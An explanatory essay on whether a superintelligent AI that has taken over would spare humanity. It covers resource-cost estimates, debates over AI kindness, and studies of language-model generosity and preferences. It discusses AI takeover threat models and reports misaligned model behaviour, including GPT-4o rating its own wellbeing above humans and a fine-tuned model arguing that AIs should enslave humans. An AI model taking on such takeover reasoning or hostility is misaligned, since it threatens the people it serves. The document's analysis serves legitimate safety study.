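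In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano adds that most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

### Is it more than a millionth?

According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the world produced about $118 trillion of goods and services in 2025. A trillionth of that is $118, close to the $100 a year that Christiano uses. A billionth is $118,000, about what one well-paid professional earns in a year, and a millionth is $118 million.

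Several kinds of spending might count as help for the weak. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (UNEP, 2026) counts $220 billion spent in 2023 on protecting, restoring or sustainably using ecosystems. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* covers 211 organizations that work on behalf of farmed animals. The University of Hong Kong's *Who gets the lion's share* (HKU, 2025) describes a study of nearly 15,000 projects to conserve particular species, which received $1.93 billion over 25 years.

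| Spending | Amount per year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems, 2023 | $220 billion | about 2,000 |
| Public spending on biodiversity and landscapes (included above) | $82.2 billion | about 750 |
| Foreign aid, 2025 | $174.3 billion | about 1,500 |
| Farmed-animal organizations, 2024 | $260 million | 2.3 |
| Species projects, 25-year average | $77 million | 0.7 of 2025 output |

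The world economy was smaller in those years, so the last figure would be a larger share of it. That figure covers only the projects in the study.

Much of the money in the first three rows benefits the people who spend it. The ecosystem total includes $15.1 billion for managing wastewater and $66.3 billion for sustainable farming, forestry and fishing. Governments also protect landscapes for hikers and for clean drinking water. Foreign aid includes the cost of housing refugees inside donor countries, and donors often have strategic motives. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from EU institutions, which was more than the donors gave directly to all the least developed countries combined.

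But Christiano's claim holds even if very little of the spending on biodiversity and foreign aid is for the recipients' own sake. If only 1% were, that 1% would still be about 22 millionths of world output. The share would have to be less than one part in 2,000 for the amount to fall below one millionth.

Another problem with using biodiversity spending as evidence is that conservationists usually try to save species and may care little about what individual animals want. They sometimes kill large numbers of rats or cats to protect rare birds. The farmed-animal organizations fit Christiano's definition better, but they pass his test only narrowly.

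But their budgets leave out what farmers and shoppers pay for better treatment. American farms keep about 300 million hens for eggs, and at least 40% now live outside cages. If this adds 20 cents to the cost of a dozen eggs, and each hen lays 25 dozen a year, the extra cost is about $600 million a year, more than twice what all 211 organizations spend. Some shoppers may buy these eggs because they expect them to taste better, but voters in California and Massachusetts have also banned cages, which is hard to explain without some concern for the hens.

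So Christiano is very probably right about the total. But he also accepts that cows get only a small part of it, and a large total doesn't help a creature that gets none.

### Who gets the money?

In the study that HKU describes, only 6% of threatened species received any funding, while almost 30% of the money went to species that weren't threatened. The European Union's LIFE program, which pays for conservation projects, shows a similar bias toward animals that people find appealing. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* reports that the program spent about €970 million on vertebrates and €150 million on invertebrates. Europe has about 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so that is roughly €540,000 per vertebrate species and €1,150 per invertebrate species. The program spent nothing on 99.94% of the invertebrate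 species.

*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites research in which plants with attractive flowers received more conservation money regardless of how close they were to extinction.

Farmers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, so the farmed-animal organizations spend about a third of a cent per animal. They spend very little on insects, which farms also raise in enormous numbers. The ASPCA alone, an American charity that mostly helps cats and dogs, takes in more than $300 million a year.

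Aid budgets can also shrink quickly. Foreign aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9%. The OECD expects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. Even after these cuts, aid would be more than a thousand times larger than a millionth of world output, but that does not help people who lost a clinic in 2025.

### Species that were cheap to save

How strongly a harmful act suggests indifference depends on its motive. People may harm others because they gain from it, because they don't bother to prevent it, or because they want the victims to suffer or disappear. An indifferent agent could act for either of the first two reasons, but the third is hostility, which is closer to the spite in the money-burning experiments.

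Neglect can wipe out a species. The Stephens Island wren was a tiny flightless bird that survived on one small island in New Zealand. In 1894, keepers moved into a new lighthouse there, and cats arrived at about the same time. Within a few years the wren was extinct. The keepers had nothing against the birds, and keeping cats off the island would have taken them very little effort.

Australia knew the Bramble Cay melomys was in danger before it went extinct. This small rodent lived only on a low coral island of about five hectares. The government adopted a recovery plan in 2008 but did little to carry it out. When researchers went to the island in 2014 to catch survivors for a captive colony, they found none. Rising seas and storms had destroyed most of the vegetation. A boat trip to trap some animals for breeding a few years earlier might have saved the species.

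Such oversights have been common. In 2012, Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that reducing the extinction risk of every species then known to be threatened would cost $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, or roughly 50 to 65 millionths of world output at the time. Governments and charities were paying only about 12% of what was needed for birds, which attract more money than most animals. Humanity spends far more on nature in total than the estimated cost of protecting these species, but has not made sure that the cheapest rescues happen.

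Conservation works when people pay for it. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it had prevented between 28 and 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. About 15 species in these groups died out, or probably did, over the same period. So among birds and mammals, the animals people like most, conservation seems to have saved more species than died out.

Species fared worse when someone profited from killing them. In the 1870s, hunters on the American plains killed millions of bison for hides worth a few dollars each, and usually left the meat to rot. Congress passed a bill to protect the bison in 1874, but President Grant let it die without his signature. Only about a thousand bison were left by the end of the 1880s. The hunters mainly wanted money, but some army officers also welcomed the slaughter because it deprived the Plains nations of food, and this hostility toward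 people made it harder to protect the animals.

People killed the thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a large dog, both for gain and out of hostility. Farmers in Tasmania blamed it for killing sheep, probably much more than it deserved, and the government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909. The government did not protect the species until July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo that September.

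### Horses and farm animals

Soares uses horses to show what happens to animals that people no longer need. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. Owners bred fewer horses and sold many for slaughter, some for dog food.

The treatment of horses is a clear case of harm for gain, but horses were not cheap to spare. At their peak, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of America's cropland. An owner who kept a retired workhorse had to feed it for years, which many farmers could hardly afford. The fall in horse numbers also overstates the harm, since breeding fewer horses doesn't hurt any existing horse.

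The United States now has between six and seven million horses, most of which do no essential work. Soares accepts that they exist because some people like having them around. The horses' history supports both sides, because affection kept the species numerous after it lost its economic use but didn't save most of the horses that were alive when tractors replaced them.

Cows have not suffered the same fate because people still want meat and milk. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the number of cows might also collapse if companies learned to grow good meat without them. But being useful hardly protects farm animals, since most broiler chickens live for about six weeks.

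People spend well over $1 trillion a year on meat, milk and eggs, thousands of times the budget of the farmed-animal organizations. Some of Christiano's critics argue that this gap makes his one-millionth claim irrelevant, because a small wish to be nice to animals doesn't help them if the wish to eat them is much larger.

UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion went into activities that damage nature in 2023, over 30 times what went into protecting and restoring it. The total includes $2.4 trillion in government subsidies for things like fossil fuels and farming. Most of the money pays for energy, food and other products, so it doesn't measure how much people want to damage nature, but it does show how little their concern for nature restrains them when they want something else.

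Caged hens are better evidence than meat-eating of how people behave when kindness is nearly free, because giving up meat would be a real sacrifice for many people. At an extra 20 cents a dozen, cage-free eggs cost less than 2 cents more each, yet most of the world's laying hens still live in cages. Many shoppers never think about the hens, and some couldn't easily afford even this. But plenty of people could pay this small amount to prevent a lot of suffering and don't.

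### Conquered and uncontacted peoples

Powerful societies have treated weaker peoples very differently depending on whether they wanted their land. In 1858, the British founded a penal colony in the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, where the Great Andamanese probably numbered at least 5,000. Epidemics killed most of them, fighting with the colonists killed others, and by 1961 only 19 were left. The British wanted a prison and didn't set out to exterminate anyone, so the harm came mostly from a mixture of pursuing their own gain and neglect.

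The Sentinelese still live on North Sentinel, a small island in the Andaman Islands. India forbids anyone to approach it, partly because visitors could bring diseases to which the islanders have no resistance. When the islanders killed an American missionary who landed in 2018, the Indian authorities made no serious attempt to punish them. The islanders' hostility has helped keep visitors away, but India could easily overpower them. It chooses to leave them alone, and gives up very little by doing so because the island has no known resource of much value.

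Ranchers and other settlers who wanted a stretch of Amazon forest in Brazil are believed to have killed nearly all of a small tribe there between the 1970s and the 1990s. One man survived. The government then closed about 8,000 hectares of that forest to outsiders so that he could live alone, as he evidently wished, and he did so until he died in 2022. The closed area was roughly a hundred-thousandth of Brazil's land, and he could offer the country nothing in return.

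Nineteenth-century California was much less generous. In 1851 and 1852, federal negotiators signed 18 treaties that would have set aside less than a tenth of the state for its native peoples. Settlers and state politicians objected that the land was too valuable, and the Senate rejected the treaties. California also spent more than $1 million on militia campaigns against Native Americans. Between 1846 and the early 1870s, disease, hunger and killing reduced their number from about 150,000 to about 30,000. The settlers gained land and gold, but many also hated the people they were driving out, and in 1851 the governor publicly predicted a war of extermination. Indifference might explain the Senate's vote, but it can't by itself explain the massacres.

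Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in 2025. It considers logging the most common threat to them, followed by mining. Most of these groups live in countries whose laws protect them, but the laws are hard to enforce in remote forests where there is money to be made.

### Who counts?

One objection to Christiano's argument is that humans' total spending on the weak doesn't show how conditional their kindness is. People are kind to those they regard as part of their group, and their kindness toward everyone else can be zero. They differ enormously in whom they include. Saint Francis is said to have preached to birds. Spinoza accepted that animals have feelings but thought people could still use them however they liked. Concern for others can include birds or leave out whole nations, so the fact that humans on average spend more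 than a millionth of their resources on the weak doesn't tell us how a particular powerful human would treat a particular victim.

Powerful people can also start protecting those they once harmed. British ships had already carried about three million Africans into slavery when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income (18,000 millionths) a year for the next 60 years. The people who benefited were far weaker than Britain and mostly unknown to the voters who paid.

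Christiano responds to examples like these by arguing that people seldom kill for arbitrarily small gains. He says they kill cows because doing so meaningfully helps with some other goal. This fits most of the cases involving large animals and other people. The hide hunters, ranchers and settlers all got something they valued, and nobody is proposing to clear North Sentinel for its timber. His argument fits insects badly, since people will poison an ants' nest to keep a patio tidy. It also doesn't explain the wren or the melomys, which died out because nobody took the trouble to protect them.

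A gain that is trivial for humanity can also matter a great deal to the person who gets it. A few dollars a hide was good money for a hunter who could shoot dozens of bison in a day. Many of the people who would have given something to save the bison lived far away and had no way to pay him to stop. A single AI in control of everything would not have that particular problem, because the agent that stood to gain from harming the victims would also be the one with any concern for them.

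## What would it cost a superintelligence to spare humanity?

How much an AI would have to care about humans to spare them depends on what share of its resources sparing them would take. To estimate that share, we need to know what the AI would give up and how much it would have.

### Food and sunlight

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts, which makes the share about two parts in a thousand trillion. Yudkowsky and Soares use the 800-gigawatt figure in another part of their book's supplement, *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*

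If the AI used electricity to grow crops under lamps and 1% of the power ended up as food, feeding everyone would take 80 trillion watts. That is almost seven times the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls today (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*), but only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

Keeping Earth's plants in natural sunlight would take much more. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disk with an area of π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun. So Earth catches a share of

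π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)²

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

A superintelligence might want that light for a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in the dark unless the AI left a gap. If the gap followed Earth around the Sun, the AI would lose only the light that Earth catches.

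But such a gap would need constant upkeep. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, so they would keep crossing the gap. The AI would have to steer them around it or turn them edge-on as they passed, and remove any that broke down. A permanent ring-shaped gap along Earth's whole orbit would be simpler. The ring would be 2π*d* long and as wide as Earth, 2*R*, so the share of sunlight escaping through it would be

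(2π*d* × 2*R*) / 4π*d*² = *R*/*d*

This is about four parts in 100,000, roughly 94,000 times as much as with the moving gap, because the ring lets light out all the way around Earth's orbit and Earth is at only one point on it at a time.

Both formulas assume a swarm just inside Earth's orbit. A swarm closer to the Sun would need a wider gap, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth. At Mercury's distance, a moving gap would have to be about 860,000 km across for the Sun's whole disk to shine on Earth, and about 14 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it. Nearly all of that light would miss Earth, but collectors farther out could catch it.

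### Waste heat

Leaving a gap might not be enough, because the swarm would also give off heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a swarm must radiate away all the energy it consumes, unless it beams some out of the system in another form. A complete swarm that used its energy locally would emit about as much energy as the Sun does now, but as infrared. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze once an AI encloses the Sun. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth might instead stay warm but go dark, which would still kill plants.

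With a gap in the swarm, Earth would receive its usual sunlight plus the swarm's infrared, roughly twice as much energy as now. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the energy it radiates, so doubling the energy raises the temperature by about 19%. Earth's average would rise from about 15°C to nearly 70°C. To prevent this, the AI would have to aim the heat elsewhere or shield Earth with a screen that let only sunlight through.

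*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) models a swarm of solar panels and finds that life on Earth could continue only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, the swarm would warm the planet. A complete swarm near Earth's orbit would raise temperatures by 140°C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* Peters also describes a partial swarm, a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, that would warm Earth by less than 3°C but collect only 4% of the Sun's power. If an AI had to use such a swarm, it would give up far more of the Sun's output to protect Earth from heat than it would by leaving a gap.

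However, the Sun's output is a tiny part of what the AI could eventually have. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilization spread across many stars could fairly easily launch a project to colonize every reachable galaxy. Ord estimates that the region we could still affect, if we set out now at close to the speed of light, contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that gave up the Sun entirely would lose at most one part in 10²¹ of those stars. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky, one commenter similarly argues that, as a share of the reachable universe, Earth's sunlight is about 10²⁰ times smaller than Yudkowsky's figure.

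### Why delay probably costs more than sunlight

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so distant galaxies are steadily becoming unreachable from Earth. Ord calculates that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or roughly three of its 20 billion galaxies. Even on the lower estimate of the number of stars, that is more than 6,000 stars a second. If sparing humans delayed the AI's expansion by one second, the AI would lose far more than if it gave up the Sun forever.

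| What the AI gives up | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | the Sun's output | 2 parts in a thousand trillion |
| Sunlight through a gap that follows Earth | the Sun's output | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |
| Sunlight through a fixed ring | the Sun's output | 4 parts in 100,000 |
| The whole Sun | reachable stars | at most 1 part in 10²¹ |
| Two days' delay | reachable galaxies | about 1 part in a trillion |
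| One month's delay | reachable galaxies | about 1 part in 60 billion |
| Five years' delay | reachable galaxies | about 1 part in a billion |

Sparing people could delay the AI because it would start out on Earth, where its industry would heat the planet. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) examines how a technological civilization's energy use warms its planet. Earth absorbs about 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as humanity now uses. By the fourth-root rule, waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 0.7°C if our energy use grew a hundredfold, and by more than 50°C if it grew 10,000-fold.

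Suppose an AI kept to the hundredfold limit and moved into space with a hundredth of the machinery it could otherwise have built on Earth. Its industry would have to double between six and seven times to catch up. That would take about a week if it doubled every day, about a month and a half if it doubled every week, and between six and seven years if it doubled every year. In the last case, the AI would lose slightly more than a billionth of the reachable galaxies by sparing Earth.

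This is only an illustration, but it shows why the speed of growth matters. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year". He thinks people who expect much faster growth, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, should expect a delay of only hours or days. He also considers climate damage from rapid industrialization a much greater threat than a Dyson swarm. Overall, he guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

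Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's notes are similar. He expects sparing humanity to delay the AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and thinks this delay would be its largest sacrifice in keeping people alive. Even a full year's delay would lose the AI only a fifth of a billionth of the galaxies it could reach, on Ord's figures. Ord's calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which is the standard view but not certain.

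The loss is still enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Yet someone who wanted as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An AI that cared mainly about the long-run total of whatever it valued would have a similar reason to be patient.

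To spare humanity, an AI would also have to guard against people and forgo the energy from burning the biosphere, but these are smaller sacrifices. Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as it receives from a day of sunlight. If so, the whole biosphere would supply less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. An AI on Earth could still use that energy to grow slightly faster, but Christiano thinks the effect would be negligible next to the delay from protecting the climate.

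The AI might also have to stop humans from sabotaging it or building a rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. The safeguards would have to be about that reliable because, on Ord's figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad, on average, as a five-year delay.

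### Saving Earth, or only the people

These estimates depend on what the AI preserves. Keeping Earth's environment intact would take the most resources, though Greenblatt thinks even that would probably use less than a billionth of what the AI has. The AI could save time by keeping people in shelters and letting the oceans boil, but it would first have to build enough shelters for eight billion people.

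The AI could give up even less by scanning people's brains and keeping only uploads, or digital copies of their minds. Greenblatt guesses that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, which on Ord's figures equals a delay of about two days. Bostrom cites estimates of 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁴² for a computer powered by a star. On those figures, eight billion minds would use less than one part in a thousand trillion of the computer's capacity. The share of the Sun's output that eight billion bodies need isn't much larger, so most of the saving would come from not having to keep a planet or shelters habitable.

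But Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person didn't consent and wouldn't accept it after thinking it over. So the trillionth figure covers an outcome that many people might not regard as survival.

One person who replied to Redwood Research's notes argued that keeping physical humans would take too many resources. Suppose keeping someone comfortable takes eight tons of matter. At a plausible physical limit, that matter could do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers could in about three billion years. But eight tons for each of eight billion people is only about one part in 90 billion of Earth's mass, and a far smaller share of all the matter the AI could reach.

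### The share is highest at the start

An AI that had just taken over would have little besides Earth. The 800 gigawatts of food energy that people need would be about 7% of the power that humanity now controls, and growing the food would take far more energy and a lot of land. All the sunlight the AI could easily collect would be falling on the planet it was trying to preserve. Once it had a Dyson swarm, the share of its power needed to supply the same 800 gigawatts would be about 30 trillion times smaller.

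The AI would also have to protect the climate during this early period, well before a swarm could block any sunlight. So the resources needed to spare humans might seem large if the AI compared them with what it owned at the time, but would seem very small compared with everything it could eventually own.

### Why cheapness is not a reason

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large that it wouldn't need Earth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the essay. Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to someone just because they ask. If he spent $77 at a time on random things,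 he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two other examples. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones at home would take almost no effort, yet hardly anyone does it. People could also easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but very few do.

These comparisons are about giving something away, but the AI would be taking sunlight that people already have. That difference could matter to an AI with a slight reluctance to do harm, since people in experiments were less likely to destroy a stranger's money than to withhold it. It wouldn't matter to an indifferent AI. If such an AI always preferred more energy, it would lose a little by leaving Earth its sunlight and gain nothing it valued, whether the loss were a thousandth of its resources or a trillionth. It also wouldn't have to choose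 between Earth and the Sun, because it could use both.

An indifferent AI might leave people alone if it wanted only a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would stop at an AI like that, because they would profit more from one that worked tirelessly on hard problems. He adds that a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to serve it, and that an AI with many goals would keep seeking energy if more energy always advanced even one of them. But training for success doesn't always produce an agent that pushes for every advantage. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* gives the example of HexHex, a program trained to win the board game Hex. Once it is certain to win, it often takes a long route, because its training rewarded winning but not speed.

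The AI might also spare people because it could trade with them. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries continue to exist. An AI might get more from using a person's share of sunlight than from anything the person could offer in return, just as a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. Critics reply that billionaires pay workers far more than $77 and that trade usually costs less than war. That objection is reasonable for an AI that humans could still fight, but much less so for one that has already taken over.

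The comparisons with Arnault, stones and ants show that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so took little. Greenblatt and Christiano don't claim otherwise. Greenblatt accepts that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, internal or external, to keep humans alive. Yudkowsky says his essay is aimed only at people whose argument relies on the size of the solar system. Christiano thinks complete indifference is possible but not the most likely reason for an AI to kill people. He argues that killing them would gain the AI so little that even a tiny preference for them to live or die would matter more than that gain.

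## Would an AI care about humans even slightly?

Christiano thinks an AI might well have a faint preference for people to live, and Soares and Yudkowsky think that is very unlikely. They argued about it in 2023, and researchers have since run experiments on language models that bear on several of their premises.

Christiano calls an agent kind if it cares whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measures kindness by the share of its resources the agent would use to help them get it. As he understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources this way.

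### The case for a trace of kindness

Humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, score well over a millionth on Christiano's measure of kindness. He therefore finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

A single example can be strong evidence that kindness is common. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that only 1% of intelligent minds are even slightly kind, and a 10% chance that 90% of them are. We then examine one mind at random and find that it is kind. That result is 90 times more likely if the second view is true, so we should now be about 91% sure of the second view.

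Any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, so we didn't pick the question because we happen to be kind. This is a reply to the objection that every species probably thinks its own quirks are universal. Christiano accepts that the objection would be fair against someone who expected AIs to like art because humans do.

He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which would give kindness many chances to appear. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate drives, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of including some concern for weaker beings. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one drive includes it is about 63%. If instead either all the drives include it or none do, the probability is 0.1%.

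A trace of kindness would be hard to remove once present. Someone who spends a millionth of their income on strangers will have practically as many surviving children as someone who spends nothing, so natural selection hardly acts on the difference. Christiano thinks the same applies to training an AI. AI companies also push toward kindness, since they train models to imitate people and then reward the models for treating users well.

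In a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, says a language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean very early in training, before developers try to shape its motives. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to end up in its motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because our ancestors had no concept of genes. Carlsmith accepts that a model could understand honesty and harmlessness perfectly well and not care about them.

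### The case against

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents. In Christiano's account of this view, our ancestors needed to trade favors, couldn't keep exact track of favors and kinship, allied with the people around them, and used empathy to predict others. The list also includes religion, belief in objective morality, and the short time evolution had to act on us after we became smart. Other evolved species might share a few of these features, but an AI would come from a very different process.

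Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If six causes each make a mind somewhat kinder, most minds will probably have a few of them. If each cause has a 50% chance of being present, about 98% of minds will have a trace of kindness when any one cause is enough, but fewer than 2% will when all six are required. Christiano assumes that the causes add up, and he complains that Yudkowsky gives no reason to think humans got an unusually favorable set.

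Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that rewarding nice behavior produces a lasting wish to be nice. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and sex because these led to survival and children, but people now buy ice cream and use condoms. An AI trained to please users might likewise acquire drives that make it behave kindly in training but differently once it has more options. Christiano answers that, by Yudkowsky's own account, similar and seemingly much weaker pressures made humans nice, and humans stayed nice when their circumstances changed.

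Christiano finds the argument about timing stronger. Humans stopped changing much once they became intelligent, whereas a company can keep training an AI long after it is smart enough to notice when kindness gets in its way. He agrees that enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it, but he doesn't think ordinary training has to consist of such tasks.

Both Christiano and Soares shifted their positions. Christiano allowed that arguments like these could lower the chance of a kind AI to about 50%, or somewhat less, but said that "~0% seems like a joke". Soares conceded at least a one-in-1,000 chance that an AI would keep existing people around in some form, though he expected it to warp them.

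Experiments on today's models won't settle how much we can infer about AIs from one evolved species, because that is a judgment about which minds belong in the same group. But researchers can test several of the other premises, such as whether trained niceness carries over to new situations, whether training penalizes or spreads particular traits, and whether more training makes models care more about pleasing whoever scores them.

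### Language models in dictator games

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, 100 imaginary units of money to share with an anonymous recipient. It gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when told in the prompt that it was "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when told it was selfish.

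A single word therefore cut its giving by more than half. Older models followed their prompts even more closely. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models told to play a selfish or competitive character consistently offered nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for patterns of activity inside Llama that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Strengthening the generous pattern made the model give more even when the prompt assigned it no character. In a trust game, where an investor gives money to a partner who may return some of it, strengthening the pattern raised the share the model handed over from 16.4% to 43.2%, while shifting the activity in the opposite direction cut it to 2.8%. The same changes barely affected the model's answers to three number puzzles.

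The model's generosity is therefore more than a memorized answer to the dictator game, but it may reflect a preference for fair division more than concern for the recipient. When Llama played the responder in an ultimatum game, the generous pattern made it demand larger offers, even though a rejection leaves the other player with nothing.

Few experiments vary the price of giving. Zhang and colleagues repeated the dictator game at prices from 0.1 to 10, and the generous pattern still increased giving, but they were testing whether its effect would carry over, not measuring how giving responds to price. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide a series of budgets much like Andreoni and Miller's. Its choices were more consistent than people's, and its estimated preference parameters differed only slightly from people's and varied less. Its choices became less consistent when the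 researchers described the prices in an unfamiliar way. Extrapolating from prices like these to a price of one billionth would be as unreliable for models as it is for students.

Thomas Cook and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits, and estimated that the models dislike inequality more than people typically do. But the models moved toward maximizing their own payoff when the researchers disguised the social side of the choice. People also become more selfish when they can avoid seeing whom they affect.

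Mood can also affect how much models give. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15. Inducing sadness led models that reason before answering to give more, as it does with people, but other models responded less consistently.

Reasoning may reduce generosity. Across the six games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), including a dictator game with 100 points, models that reason step by step generally cooperated less than models that don't. That would be a bad sign if it held for much smarter systems. In Llama, however, the features related to fairness were mostly also active on problems needing several steps of reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always reduce giving.

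All these models gave much more than a weakly prosocial agent would, but they gave up nothing to do it, since a language model can't spend $50. They also learned from text full of people who approve of sharing, so their giving may just be imitation. Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich (2025) found some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. An early OpenAI model took the larger payoff in a task that involved nobody else but shared in the dictator game, and telling it to ignore past research on such games changed little. This doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way if it had something of its own at stake.

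### Human lives and hostility

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes with larger stakes, such as saving different numbers of people from terminal illness. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently. In the function for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life was worth about as much as ten American lives, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

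The ratios are alarming, but they make sense only if the model puts a positive value on all these lives. An agent can also rate itself above any human and still spare humans when that takes almost nothing. The shape of the fitted formula is a bigger concern:

value of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Under this formula, saving eight billion people instead of four billion adds only as much value as saving two people instead of one. An AI with such preferences might see little reason to spare everyone once it had spared a few thousand. But the formula summarizes answers to survey questions, and we don't know that a model would act on those answers. A forced choice can also make a very slight preference, or a habit of wording, look like a ranking of nationalities.

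We would learn more about slight preferences from tests in which helping or harming costs nothing, but such tests seem rare. In 2023, John Horton gave GPT-3 some of Charness and Rabin's choices, including the Berkeley choice in which helping a stranger was free. The model mostly followed the motive he had told it to have, whether that was fairness, the largest total payoff or its own payoff.

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known evidence of hostility by accident. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes argued that AIs should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. Hostility also did not appear when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a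 class.

The model only produced text and had no way to hurt anyone, but it also had nothing to gain from being nasty, so its behavior resembles spite. This is also a problem for the argument that messy minds are likely to contain a trace of kindness, because they could contain a trace of cruelty for the same reasons. A model trained on human writing learns to imitate cruel people too, and a fairly small amount of further training was enough to bring out that behavior.

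### Which traits does training spread?

Most of an advanced model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Biologists have a formula for how selection changes a trait, which George Price published in 1970, and AI researchers have begun to apply it to this process. Its main part is

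change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a response shows, *w* is how strongly training favors that response, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Suppose 10% of responses show some concern for bystanders, and training favors those responses 10% more strongly than the rest. After one round, their share rises to about 10.9%. If training favors both kinds equally, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 10%.

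This makes precise Christiano's claim that selection against a trace of concern for humans is weak. If that concern reduced *w* by one part in a billion, halving its odds relative to indifference would take about 700 million rounds, and random variation would outweigh an effect that small.

But a trait can also spread or vanish because it is correlated with something else that is rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward for an action depended on its quality. Each action also had a trait that was correlated with quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

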